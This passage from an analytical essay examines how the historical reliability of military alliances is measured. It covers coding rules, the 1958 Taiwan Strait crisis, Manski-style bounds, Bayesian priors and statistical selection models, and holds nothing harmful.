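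Neither unit suits every purpose. A state under attack may care most about whether its strongest ally comes, but neither method measures this. A count by ally gives Luxembourg the same weight as the United States.

### How much fighting counts as help

A researcher also needs a rule for when a state has taken part in a war. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann use a dataset by Dan Reiter, Allan Stam and Michael Horowitz, which counts a state as a participant if it suffered at least 100 battle deaths or contributed at least 1,000 troops. The Correlates of War project, an older standard source on wars, uses similar thresholds but requires the 1,000 personnel to be in active combat. Leeds and colleagues depart from that project's guidelines in some of their coding, and according to Storm they do not state a threshold of their own.

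Fixed thresholds disadvantage small states. An ally that sends 800 soldiers and loses twenty counts as having defaulted under either rule, even if it sent most of its soldiers, while a great power can meet the same threshold with a token force. The rules also don't count weapons, intelligence, money or bases, which may matter more to the state under attack than another thousand troops.

A conflict must also meet a separate threshold to count as a war. In the data that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann use, it must be fought between recognised states and cause at least 500 battle deaths within twelve months. Help that arrives early enough to keep deaths below 500 is therefore not counted as a test of the alliance or as an honoured commitment, while help that arrives too late to prevent a larger war can be counted as both. The threshold does not always bias the count in the same direction, but it does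 exclude some of the most successful assistance.

### One pact in seven wars

Storm reproduces Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's list of 44 tests of defence alliances from 1945 onwards. Fourteen of the entries are multilateral organisations or treaties, and the Arab League's pact accounts for half of these. It appears seven times, from the Sinai war of 1956 to the Iraq War of 2003, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code it as broken each time.

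Overlapping treaties also cause the same decision to be counted more than once. Saudi Arabia had promised to help Egypt through the Arab League, a bilateral pact and a pact that also included Yemen. Its decision to stay out of the Sinai war is therefore counted in three entries, all coded as broken. The Six Day War accounts for six entries, only one of them coded as honoured.

*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* finds that the low rate at which multilateral alliances were honoured after 1945 is due to a few closely related cases. Related cases provide less evidence than the same number of separate ones. If governments stayed out of several wars for the same reasons, their absences are closer to a single fact about those governments than to several facts about multilateral treaties. A planner in a different alliance should therefore give those absences less weight.

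The low rate in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, however, remains when repeated entries are dropped. They code all 14 multilateral entries as broken, so the multilateral rate would still be zero without the repeats. Of the other 30 entries, only six, or 20%, were honoured. The rate is also low when each war is given equal weight. The 44 entries come from 20 wars, and the average of the rates within each war is about 16%. The repetition does reduce the amount of evidence, which is nearer to 20 observations than to 44.

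Five of these entries come from two wars between members of the same pact, the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the war between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969. The coding rules correctly count an attack on a partner as a violation, but such violations provide little evidence of whether allies will help against a common enemy.

### How few alliances face a test

Storm combined Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's tests with a database of all known alliances, making it possible to compare the number of defence promises in force with the number tested in war.

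| Defence alliances | 1816–1944 | 1945–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Active at some point in the period | 104 | 178 |
| Tests | 59 | 43 |
| Tests per year | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Share of alliances tested at least once | 53% | 19% |
| Share of tests honoured | 61% | 13.95% |

Storm reports every figure here except the 61%, which follows from the others. Alliances were honoured in 41.18% of all 102 tests, or 42 times, and in 13.95% of the 43 later tests, or six times. That leaves 36 of the 59 earlier tests, or 61%.

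(The later rate may be slightly too high. Storm's list has one more entry than the 43 tests in the total, and one of its six honoured entries is an offence pact from the end of the Second World War with no defence clause. Without it, five of 43 defence pacts held, or about 12%.)

The number of tests per year rose after 1945, but the share of alliances tested fell because states signed many more alliances. Of the 265 defence alliances in the database, 161 began in 1945 or later. The difference between the two shares is too large to ignore, although they are not quite comparable because longer alliances have more chances to be tested. A better comparison would use tests per year of alliance.

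The United States had 19 defence alliances with 71 states between 1945 and 2003. Storm says that war tested five of these alliances, but the five tests listed involve only four treaties because the treaty with Taiwan appears twice. Five is 26% of the alliances and four is 21%, both close to the 19% for all states. Storm notes that the tests occurred in places where conflict was already fairly likely.

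Counting more kinds of conflict would help only a little. Storm recommends including attacks by non-state groups, now that wars between states have become rarer. This would add NATO to the tested alliances, but most of the others would remain untested.

### The Taiwan Strait in 1958

One of the five American tests shows how difficult the coding can be even when the documents are good. On 23 August 1958 the People's Republic of China began a heavy bombardment of Kinmen and Matsu, small islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Kinmen is about two kilometres from the mainland. By then about a third of Taiwan's forces were stationed on the two island groups, so losing the islands could have endangered the government. Chinese guns fired almost 475,000 rounds at Kinmen by 6 October, killed 489 soldiers, and cut off the islands' supplies for several weeks.

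#### What the treaty required

The United States and Taiwan signed a Mutual Defense Treaty in 1954. Each declared that it would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes" if the other's territories in the West Pacific came under armed attack. The treaty did not specify what kind of action, how much, or by when. Almost all American bilateral defence treaties use this formula. In Taiwan's case, the ambiguity was meant to restrain both Beijing and Taipei by leaving them uncertain what Washington would do.

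Other documents were more definite. In 1955 Congress authorised President Eisenhower to use force to protect Taiwan, and related positions such as the offshore islands if he judged this necessary for Taiwan's defence. A 1957 National Security Council paper stated that American forces would help defend the islands on the same condition. In 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said publicly that the islands had become increasingly related to Taiwan's defence.

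Storm concludes that the trigger had occurred and that the United States had to take some defensive measure. It is less clear whether the United States had to use force. Some analysts hold that the treaty imposed no strict duty to respond militarily, while the few legal analyses Storm found mostly conclude that it did.

#### What the United States did

The United States sent Taiwan artillery and air-to-air missiles, and the missiles helped Taiwanese pilots win several air battles. Washington built up the Seventh Fleet to five aircraft carriers, three cruisers, 41 destroyers and escorts, and seven attack submarines. American ships escorted supply convoys through international waters towards the islands, under orders not to fire unless provoked. On 24 August the destroyer *Hopewell* went to help a Nationalist landing ship that Chinese torpedo boats were attacking, and the boats withdrew without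 firing on the destroyer.

The preparations went much further. American planners drew up options for nuclear strikes on the mainland, and in September the United States landed howitzers on Kinmen that could fire nuclear shells. Morton Halperin, who wrote a now-declassified government history of the crisis, concluded that Eisenhower was fully prepared to use tactical nuclear weapons. But American forces never used force. Supplies were getting through by late September, and on 6 October China declared a ceasefire on condition that the American escorts stopped. China later resumed shelling, but only on odd-numbered days.

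#### How each rule scores the case

| Coding rule | Result for the United States |
|---|---|
| Did it join its ally's war? | Broken |
| Did it put 1,000 personnel into active combat or suffer 100 deaths? | Broken |
| Did it take part in the war, as Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code participation? | Broken |
| Did it "act", as the words of the treaty require? | Honoured |
| Did its help achieve the purpose of the treaty? | Honoured |
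| Was Taiwan itself under attack, leaving the islands aside? | No test |
| Would it have fought if lesser help had failed? | Unknown |

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code the United States as a defaulter because its force did not fight. The size of the force was not the reason, since the crews of five aircraft carriers number far more than 1,000. Storm thinks this verdict is wrong, or at least too crude, because the help appears to have been enough to deter a further attack, which was the purpose of the alliance.

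A rule based on success has much in its favour, but it makes the ally's score depend on what the attacker does. If China had pressed on while the American ships stood by, the same convoys and missiles would have been part of a broken promise. The correct score depends on whether the United States would have fought, and nobody found out because China held back. It would be more accurate to record the test as unfinished than to count the promise as honoured or broken.

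Records of a government's private deliberations are evidence about what it would do, even when it never has to act. They provide good evidence that Eisenhower was ready to fight, but this can't count as an instance of fighting, since leaders do change their minds when the moment comes. An analyst could reasonably use these documents to raise an estimate of American reliability in 1958 without changing the observed honouring rate.

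The case was also nearly left out of the data. The 489 soldiers killed on Kinmen are just short of the 500 battle deaths required for a war, so deaths elsewhere in the fighting must have taken the crisis over the threshold. If American help had ended the crisis somewhat sooner, it might not have counted as a war, and the United States would have one fewer broken promise on its record. That change would have been fair in this instance, since the United States did help.

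Recoding this test as honoured would raise the post-1945 rate for defence pacts from six out of 43 to seven, or from 14% to 16%. A larger uncertainty is how many other commitments coded as broken would be recoded after similar scrutiny. Storm chose this crisis partly because its documents are unusually complete, and most of the other cases would be harder to reassess. Storm suggests scoring support on a scale instead of as honoured or broken. This would capture cases like this one but require a judgement about how much help each vague promise called for.

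### Separating coding from selection

If researchers scored the same allies in the same wars differently, the difference between their counts comes from coding. Selection concerns which allies faced a test.

By this standard, the rise in the share of alliances honoured, from about 25% to 74.5%, is mainly a coding difference. The periods are not identical, but Leeds and colleagues' main change was to ask what each treaty required. The gap between Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's 50% and the two thirds in Chiba and colleagues' study probably has a similar cause, since both cover roughly two centuries of wars and the later study uses updated data and alternative rules. Selection cannot explain why two researchers disagree about the same war, but their choice of war data can affect which wars they count, so the effects of coding and selection cannot be fully separated.

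Different rules do not explain why the share of defence pacts honoured in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data fell from 61% to 14%, because the same rules apply before and after 1945. An unpublished 2003 paper by Leeds and Jennifer Gigliotti-Labay, which Storm knows only through another article, also suggests a decline. It put the rate at 52% for 1816 to 1991, compared with 74.5% for the years up to 1944.

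Treaties written after 1945 tend to be vaguer about military obligations, so the same rule that requires troops may count more acceptable responses as violations than it did in the nineteenth century. The corrections discussed so far are too small to account for the fall. Counting ANZUS in Korea and the United States in 1958 as honoured, and counting the Arab League once instead of seven times, gives eight out of 37, or 22%. To get back to 61%, about 15 more of the remaining broken commitments would have to count as honoured.

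Selection could explain the rest of the fall in the honouring rate, at least arithmetically. Suppose that defence alliances were as reliable after 1945 as the earlier rate suggests, with 61% certain to hold and 39% certain to fail. The honouring rate would then be 14% if war tested the unreliable alliances almost ten times as often as the reliable ones. Since 19% of all alliances were tested, that means about 4% of the reliable ones and 42% of the unreliable ones. This difference is large but not absurd in a period when nuclear weapons protected many of the strongest alliances. States may also have become less willing to fight for their allies, and the honouring rate alone is not enough to distinguish that from a change in who gets attacked.

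Comparing the traits of tested and untested alliances offers some independent evidence. Raymond Kuo, in an unpublished manuscript that Storm cites, finds that alliances which war never challenged tend to have more democratic members and considerably more trade between them. Leeds found that non-democratic states were more likely to violate their treaties, as were states whose power or policymaking processes had changed since they signed. If both findings hold, untested alliances should be more reliable than tested ones, and the observed rate is too low. (Other scholars dispute that democracies are more reliable.)

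Major-power status suggests the reverse. Leeds also found that major powers were more likely to default because, she argues, they suffer less when they break an agreement. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann note that major powers are scarce among their tests and relatively weak states are common. If major powers are less dependable allies, their scarcity makes the record look better than it should. But Leeds could observe major powers only in the wars that tested them. If rivals mostly challenged major powers' marginal commitments, as Fearon's argument implies, those powers might have defaulted often in her data and still have been ready to fight for the allies they cared about most.

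## Bounds, small samples and what an untested record shows

The traits of untested alliances give mixed, indirect evidence of how they would have behaved if tested. If we assume nothing about how tests arise, we can infer very little from the record. Working out how little makes it easier to see what we gain from each further assumption, such as a theory of who gets attacked.

### The range without assumptions

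Suppose war tests a share *s* of all alliances, and the tested ones keep their promises at a rate *h*. Call the average reliability of the untested alliances *u*. The average over all alliances is then

$$E[q] = s\,h + (1-s)\,u$$

The record supplies *s* and *h*. It contains no information about *u*, which is a probability and so lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Setting *u* to each extreme in turn gives

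$$s\,h \;\le\; E[q] \;\le\; s\,h + (1-s)$$

In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski (1988) derived this result for surveys with missing answers. Econometricians call the two limits worst-case bounds because they rest on no assumptions and are therefore the widest range consistent with the data (*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, 2020). The distance between them is 1 − *s*, the share of unobserved cases.

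Manski's own example was a study that interviewed 106 homeless men in Minneapolis in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. The researchers found 64, of whom 21 had a home. The true share was therefore between 20% (21 out of 106), if none of the 42 missing men had found a home, and 59% (63 out of 106), if all of them had. An analyst who ignored the missing men would have reported 33% (21 out of 64), which is correct only if the missing men were as likely to have found a home as the men who were found.

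For defence alliances from 1945 to 2003, the counts described earlier give *s* = 0.19 and *h* = 0.14. The lower bound is 0.19 × 0.14, or about 3%, and the upper bound is 81 percentage points higher, at about 84%.

This is only an illustration, because the 19% is a share of alliances while the 14% is a share of tests, and some alliances were tested several times. The mismatch has a limited effect, because with 19% of alliances tested, the range is 81 points wide whatever the honouring rate, and it can't begin above 19% or end below 81%.

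The same calculation for 1816 to 1944, when 53% of alliances were tested and 61% of tests were honoured, gives a range of 32% to 79%. Manski also shows how to bound the difference between two groups. The lower bound is the bottom of the first group's range minus the top of the second's, and the upper bound is the top of the first group's range minus the bottom of the second's. Average reliability after 1945 could therefore have been anywhere from 77 percentage points lower than before to 51 points higher, so the drop in the observed rate from 61% to 14% is compatible with alliances having become more reliable.

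If average reliability was the same in both periods, it must lie in both ranges. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) illustrates this reasoning with three clinicians whose patients have survival probabilities of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all patients have the same chance of survival, it must be between 50% and 60%. In the alliance data, the earlier range of 32% to 79% sits entirely inside the later one, so the post-1945 record does not narrow it.

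Many statisticians dislike bounds this wide. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a similar worst-case treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. Manski replies that researchers should accept that they cannot draw conclusions as strong as they would like. Stronger assumptions give narrower but less believable answers, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Cochran's objection applies here, since a defence planner can do almost nothing with "3% to 84%". But the range does show that anyone who applies the 14% to alliances in general has assumed that testing is unrelated to reliability, which few people would defend if they had to state it.

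### Assuming a direction

An analyst can assume something weaker than random testing without assuming nothing at all. For example, they can assume that one group is more reliable than another without specifying by how much. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* describes the general idea as replacing equalities with weak inequalities.

A close parallel to the alliance problem comes from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when tests were rare and doctors did not give them out at random. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, report that by 6 April 2020 about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had had a test. The worst-case ranges for the share infected ran from almost nothing to almost everyone. But people generally needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test, so Manski and Molinari assumed that infection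 was no more common among the untested than among the tested. This put a ceiling on the untested group, and the upper bounds fell to 52% in Illinois, 65% in New York and 51% in Italy. (They would have fallen further, but Manski and Molinari also allowed for 10% to 40% of negative results being wrong.)

The equivalent for alliances is that tested alliances are no more reliable on average than untested ones. If so, *u* is at least *h*, and so is the average over all alliances. The observed rate is then a lower bound, and the range for the post-1945 period narrows from 3–84% to 14–84%.

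The opposite assumption, that tested alliances are at least as reliable as the others, makes the observed rate an upper bound and gives a range of 3% to 14%. The two ranges overlap only at 14%, so an analyst who assumes the wrong direction will probably get a range that excludes the true rate.

The direction of the bias isn't obvious, because members of weak alliances may give way before a dispute becomes a war. In the earlier example, where challengers and targets could both recognise a weak alliance, the observed rate was 82% and the true average was 78%. An analyst who took 82% as a lower bound would have been wrong, even though the challengers preferred weak alliances.

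The assumption is safer when applied only to the stage of the crisis that supports it. Suppose a share *e* of disputes reaches war. We can assume that the alliances drawn into disputes are no more reliable than alliances in general, without assuming anything about which disputes escalate. Average reliability in disputes is at least *e* × *h*, its value if every ally in a dispute that ended before war would have defaulted, and the average over all alliances can't be lower than that. In the same example, 4.6 of the 20 expected disputes reach war, so the lower bound falls from 82% to 19%. The bound is now correct, but it is far below the true average of 78%.

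For the period after 1945, the assumption that tested alliances are no more reliable than untested ones still seems much more plausible than its opposite. The opposite would mean that at least six in seven untested alliances would have failed if tested, and this group includes NATO, which no war between states tested by these criteria. This judgement relies on knowledge of particular alliances rather than on the count.

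### Limiting the strength of selection

An analyst may be willing to assume something about the strength of selection as well as its direction. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) does this with an odds ratio. The odds of a test are the chance of being tested divided by the chance of not being tested. Let κ be the odds of a test for alliances that would keep their promise, divided by the odds for alliances that would break it. A κ of 1 means that testing is unrelated to reliability, and a κ below 1 means that unreliable alliances are more likely to be tested.

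Stoye's formula also corrects for inaccurate medical tests. If we suppose that researchers always code the outcome of a war correctly, it simplifies to

$$E[q] = h\;\frac{1+(\kappa-1)\,s\,(1-h)}{\kappa\,(1-h)+h}$$

With the post-1945 figures, this gives:

| Odds of a test for unreliable alliances, relative to reliable ones | κ | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 84% |
| 16 times as high | 1/16 | 61% |
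| 10 times as high | 1/10 | 53% |
| 5 times as high | 1/5 | 39% |
| Twice as high | 1/2 | 23% |
| The same | 1 | 14% |
| Half as high | 2 | 9% |
| Negligible | Unlimited | 3% |

The top and bottom rows are the worst-case bounds. An analyst who believes that the odds are between one and five times as high for unreliable alliances gets a range of 14% to 39%. Allowing for some selection the other way, down to half the odds, widens this to 9–39%. To explain away the whole fall from 61%, the odds would have to be 16 times as high, which is a demanding requirement even if rivals are good judges of alliances. (In the earlier calculation the unreliable alliances were tested almost ten times as often. Odds ratios are larger than ratios of frequencies when tests are common in one group.)

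In medicine, fairly weak limits of this kind can answer a specific question. Stoye assumed only that testing did not favour the uninfected and that the tests detected 70% to 95% of infections. These assumptions placed the fatality rate in Italy well above that of influenza by mid-April 2020, contrary to widely reported speculation. Researchers could also use data on symptoms and testing to judge which κ was plausible. Alliances have no comparable source of data, so researchers must choose κ from their reading of individual crises and from the models of how challengers behave. A range with its κ stated is still easier to argue about than a single corrected figure, because a critic can look up the answer under a different κ.

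### What a few tests can establish

The 14% rate, treated as exact so far, is an estimate from 43 tests, in which six promises were kept. If the tests were independent draws from the same population, Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 27%.

The tests are not independent, however. If each war supplies *m* cases and the outcomes within a war have correlation *r*, then *n* cases carry about as much information as

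$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. The 43 tests come from about 20 wars, so *m* is a little over 2. With a correlation of 0.5, the 43 tests are worth about 27 independent ones, and with perfect correlation they are worth 20. Three successes in 20 independent tests would give an interval of about 5% to 36%. Even this may be too narrow, since it ignores the connection between, for example, the Arab League's failures in different wars.

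These intervals cover only sampling error, and the uncertainty about the untested alliances is far larger. If we let the true rate among tested alliances be anywhere from 7% to 27%, the worst-case range for all alliances widens only from 3–84% to about 1–86%. More tests of the same kind would reduce the smaller source of uncertainty.

For a single alliance, sampling error matters a great deal. Take an ally that has passed every test so far. If its reliability is *q*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests is *q*ⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of *q* at which an unbroken record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

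$$q_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

One success gives a lower bound on reliability of only 5%. Five give 55% and ten give 74%. It takes 29 successes without a failure to support a claim of 90% reliability, and 59 to support 95%. An alliance tested in 2% of years would need about 1,450 years to collect 29 tests. If we count the single activation of NATO's mutual defence clause as a promise kept, that record alone excludes only reliabilities below 5%. People who are confident in NATO must be relying mostly on other evidence, such as its joint forces and its members' interests, and they are right to do so.

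The same arithmetic applies to a record of failures. The five American tests in the post-war data, all coded as broken, are compatible with a reliability of up to 45%. If we treat the two from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador as one, the limit rises to 53%. Even if the coding is correct, such a record falls well short of proving that an ally is worthless.

### Starting from a prior

People rarely know nothing about an alliance before its first test. Bayesian statistics expresses what they believe as a probability distribution over *q*, called a prior, and revises it as outcomes arrive. The usual choice for a probability is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *k* promises kept and *m* broken, the revised mean is

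$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+k+m}$$

The prior therefore works like a record of *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures, and their sum determines how much a new test moves the estimate.

| Prior | Before any test | After 1 kept | After 2 kept | After 1 broken | After 2 broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% | 75% | 33% | 25% |
| Beta(8, 2) | 80% | 82% | 83% | 73% | 67% |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 80% | 90% | 93% | 40% | 27% |

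The first prior treats every reliability as equally likely. The other two have the same mean but lead to very different conclusions. Beta(8, 2) describes someone who thinks most allies are fairly dependable and that even good ones sometimes fail, so one broken promise lowers the estimate by only seven percentage points. Beta(0.8, 0.2) describes someone who thinks most allies either always come or never do, so a single failure halves the estimate.

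Two analysts can therefore agree on an ally's expected reliability, watch the same war, and disagree sharply afterwards without either having made a mistake. With only one or two tests, the estimate depends heavily on how much each analyst thinks allies vary in reliability, and the published averages do not measure that variation.

The Beta formula uses only the outcome of a test. If challengers choose weak alliances, being tested is also evidence. In the original example of the hundred alliances, strong alliances were expected to keep 7.2 promises and weak ones 3.6. An alliance that has just kept its promise is therefore strong with probability two thirds, and its expected reliability is 70%. This is more than the 54% we would have estimated when the war began, but less than the 78% for an alliance picked at random. If the alliance breaks its promise, the estimate falls to 35%. In this example,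 an alliance with no record looks more reliable than one that has been tested once and kept its promise.

### When quiet years are evidence

That last result depends on rivals knowing something about the alliances they choose to test. If they do, a year without a challenge is also evidence about an alliance's reliability. Suppose an alliance is equally likely to be strong, with a reliability of 0.9, or weak, with a reliability of 0.3. Rivals challenge a strong alliance in 2% of years and a weak one in 10%. Expected reliability is initially 0.60.

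A strong alliance goes unchallenged in a given year with probability 0.98 and a weak one with probability 0.90, so each quiet year multiplies the odds that the alliance is strong by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. Over 20 quiet years, the odds rise from 1 to about 5.5. The probability that the alliance is strong is then about 0.85, and its expected reliability is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.85, or about 0.81. After 50 quiet years, its expected reliability is about 0.89.

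A challenge is five times as likely against a weak alliance as against a strong one, so observing one divides the odds that the alliance is strong by five. This cancels the effect of about 19 quiet years. After 20 quiet years and then a challenge, expected reliability is back to 0.61. The peacetime estimate therefore overstates how reliable the ally will be when it is needed.

Quiet years are evidence about an ally's reliability only if the two challenge rates differ. If rivals challenge strong and weak alliances equally often, each quiet year multiplies the odds by 1, so even a century of peace does not change the estimate of whether the ally would fight.

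One reason to doubt that the rates differ as much as 2% and 10% is that rivals may be poor judges of reliability. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) argues that leaders act on expectations of how third parties will respond, and can form inconsistent estimates of their rivals' resolve. If rivals could only partly tell the types apart and challenged them in 4% and 8% of years, 20 years without a challenge would raise expected reliability to 0.72 instead of 0.81.

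Rivals may also have no reason to attack. Storm suggests that American alliances may have gone untested because deterrence succeeded, and that this should then count as reliability. But the trade and democratic government that Kuo found in untested alliances are usually associated with less conflict anyway. An alliance between states that nobody wants to fight will stay untested whether or not its members would defend each other.

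Suppose there is a 50% chance that an alliance, whether strong or weak, has no rival with a motive to attack, and that the 2% and 10% rates apply otherwise. Twenty quiet years then raise expected reliability only from 0.60 to 0.66. It peaks there after about 25 years, then slowly falls back towards 0.60. The longer the quiet lasts, the more likely it is that no rival ever had a motive, and this explanation fits a weak alliance as well as a strong one.

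Deterrence can also succeed without a reliable ally. If an ally has nuclear weapons, even a small chance that the ally will fight may deter a rival. Strong and weak alliances would then both go unchallenged, so the lack of challenges would be evidence that the alliance is useful but not much evidence that the ally would fight. This may be enough for a government that wants to avoid war, but it is less reassuring for one deciding how much of its own army to keep.

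The calculation assumes that rivals made no threats at all, but datasets of wars can show only that no war occurred. If, as earlier, half of the challenges to strong alliances and one in twenty of those to weak ones escalate, strong alliances face war in 1% of years and weak ones in 0.5%. Twenty years without a war would then slightly lower expected reliability, from 0.60 to 0.58. An analyst needs to check whether the members kept the peace by making concessions before treating a peaceful record as a good sign.

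Because of these problems, it helps to look for occasions when a rival had a motive to attack but held back. Suppose such an occasion arises in one year out of five, and the rival attacks 10% of the time against a strong alliance and 50% of the time against a weak one, which gives the same annual rates of 2% and 10%. A year known to have had no such occasion doesn't change the odds that the alliance is strong. Each occasion on which the rival held back multiplies them by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so it counts as much as about seven ordinary quiet years, and three count as much as slightly more than 20. Archives sometimes record such decisions, as with the German inquiries before the Venezuelan crisis. A few well-documented cases in which a government wanted to attack but concluded that the ally would fight could be more informative than decades of peace with no known cause.

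## Statistical models that correct for selection

Historians seldom find a document that explains why a rival did not attack, so for most alliances researchers have only a list of wars and some measurable traits of the states involved, such as their trade, their armies and the distance between them. Several statistical methods use these traits to estimate how untested allies would have behaved. Each method gives a single estimate instead of the range that the bounds gave, but requires an assumption that researchers cannot confirm from the war record.

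### Weighting the tests

If war tests only one strong alliance in ten, each strong alliance in the record has to represent ten. Inverse-probability weighting does this by counting each test 1/*t* times, where *t* is again the alliance's probability of facing a test. For the hundred alliances it works out as follows:

| | Expected tests | Weight (1/*t*) | Weighted tests | Weighted tests kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
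| Strong | 8 | 10 | 80 | 72 |
| Weak | 12 | 1.67 | 20 | 6 |
| All | 20 | | 100 | 78 |

The weighted honouring rate is 78%, which is the true average, while the unweighted rate is 54%. Weighting works because multiplying by 1/*t* cancels the *t* in E[*qt*] and leaves E[*q*].

The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. The eight tests of strong alliances now carry 80% of the weight, so by the standard formula for unequal weights, the 20 tests provide about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

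Weighting fails for alliances with almost no chance of a test. Suppose the chance for strong alliances were 0.001 instead of 0.1. About 92% of the time, the record would contain no strong alliances, and the weighted rate would be the weak alliances' 30%. Otherwise there would usually be one test of a strong alliance, with a weight of 1,000 against a combined weight of about 20 for the weak ones. The estimate would then be about 99% if that ally honoured its commitment and under 1% if it didn't. These errors would average out over many repetitions of history, but we observe only one history. If *t* is zero, there is no weight to apply, and we have only the worst-case bounds for those alliances.

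The researcher must also know *t*. A researcher who could not tell strong alliances from weak ones would weight every test equally and get 54% again. In practice, researchers estimate *t* from measured traits and must assume that, among alliances with the same traits, testing is unrelated to reliability. This is a strong assumption, because rivals use diplomats and spies to learn things about alliances that no dataset records.

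### Allowing for hidden causes

The probit model with selection, which dates from the early 1980s, drops that assumption. It has one equation for testing and one for honouring:

$$\text{a test occurs if}\quad x_1\beta_1+\varepsilon_1>0$$

$$\text{the ally keeps its promise if}\quad x_2\beta_2+\varepsilon_2>0$$

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are measured traits, and *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the weights that the researcher wants to estimate. The terms *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ stand for everything the researcher did not measure. The model assumes that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the two have a correlation *ρ*. The probability that a test occurs and the ally passes it is then

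$$\Phi_2(x_1\beta_1,\;x_2\beta_2;\;\rho)$$

where Φ₂ is the cumulative distribution of two normal variables with that correlation. Dividing this by the probability of a test gives the observed honouring rate for alliances with those traits. Their underlying reliability comes from the second equation alone, as Φ(*x*₂*β*₂), the ordinary normal probability.

A negative *ρ* means that the unmeasured factors that bring on a test also make default more likely, as when a rival has heard about a private quarrel between the allies. A positive *ρ* means that those factors make honouring more likely, as when a target refuses to concede because it has a secret assurance from its ally. For a group of alliances with an underlying reliability of 78% and a 20% chance of a test, the observed rate of honouring is 78% if *ρ* is 0, 53% if *ρ* is −0.5 and 95% if *ρ* is 0.5.

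To estimate *ρ*, the researcher needs a variable that affects testing but not honouring. Suppose a second group of alliances is also 78% reliable but, for a reason unrelated to honouring, has a 60% chance of a test. With *ρ* at −0.5, the observed honouring rate is 69% in this group, compared with 53% in the first. The first group's rate is lower because its tests are rarer and fall only on alliances with unusually bad hidden traits, whereas more frequent tests also reach ordinary alliances. The gap between the two rates therefore indicates how strong the hidden selection is.

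This reasoning fails if the variable also affects honouring, because the second group might then be more reliable. Without a variable that affects whether alliances are tested but not whether they are honoured, the software still estimates *ρ*, but the estimate depends on assuming that the hidden causes are normally distributed, which nobody can check for the untested alliances.

Few variables affect the challenger's decision to attack without also affecting the ally's decision to fight, because both sides weigh most of the same things. A stronger challenger is more likely to attack, but it is also harder for the ally to fight. Distance, terrain and the value of the disputed territory also matter to both sides. A challenger that anticipates the ally's choice will also react to whatever influences that choice, so those variables belong in both equations. Political turmoil in the challenger's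 capital might affect only the decision to attack, since it can start a war for reasons unrelated to the alliance. But the ally may see the turmoil as a sign that the war will be easy to win.

*Strategy and Selection in International Relations* (Signorino 2002) explains that if selection depends on the outcome under study, or on hidden causes of it, the estimated effect of a trait is wrong even for the cases in the sample. Researchers sometimes state that their findings apply only to the wars in their sample, but this does not avoid the problem. A historian can still report what share of tested allies kept their promises, but not how much a trait such as trade or democracy contributed to that share.

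### Smith's estimates of reliability

Researchers applied this type of model to alliances fairly early, and Signorino lists Smith's 1996 study as an example. Smith starts with two states at war and a third that might join. Intervention changes who is likely to win, and states prefer to fight wars they expect to win, so a state should be more willing to fight if it expects help. He estimated the reliability of alliances and used those estimates to explain which states became involved in conflict. States with unreliable allies were more likely than those with reliable allies to surrender when attacked.

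Because of these surrenders, some allies that would have defaulted never appear in the war record, a sampling bias that Smith discusses. A selection model can address this bias because, unlike a simple count of wars, it treats the outbreak of war as partly a result of how reliable the ally seemed.

The attackers' preference for unreliable alliances in Smith's 1995 model lowers the observed rate of honouring, while the surrenders raise it. To the extent that both effects come from unmeasured factors, the first makes *ρ* more negative and the second makes it more positive. An estimate of *ρ* gives only their net effect, so a value near zero could mean that neither is present or that both are strong and offset each other.

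States may respond more strongly to their allies' reliability than Smith's figures suggest. Estimates of reliability contain error, and error in an explanatory variable usually makes its effect look smaller than it is.

### Modelling what the challenger expects

The selection probit estimates the chance of a test by adding up the measured traits, but a challenger that thinks ahead would multiply some of them. In the earlier derivation, the ally's arrival reduced the challenger's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.3. If the challenger's belief that the ally will fight rises from 0.3 to 0.9, its expected gain from attacking falls by 24% of the stakes. With a small ally that reduces the chance of winning only to 0.6, the same change in belief lowers the gain by 6% of the stakes. An equation that adds up traits gives reliability the same effect in both cases.

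Signorino's strategic models build the challenger's calculation into the first equation. In the basic version, one state decides whether to attack, and the state it attacks either resists or capitulates. If *p* is the probability of resistance, the first state attacks when

$$(1-p)\,U_{\text{capitulation}}+p\,U_{\text{war}}-U_{\text{status quo}}+\varepsilon_1>0$$

where each *U* is the measured part of the attacker's payoff from that ending. The model derives *p* from the second state's own payoffs. To apply it to alliances, we can make the ally the second state and let *p* be the chance that it fights.

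Signorino's earlier versions assumed that the hidden parts of the two states' payoffs were independent. In 2002 he allowed them to be correlated. The attacker can then use its private information, which the researcher does not have, to guess what the other state will do, so for every case in the data a computer has to find the value of *ε*₁ at which the attacker would be indifferent between attacking and holding back.

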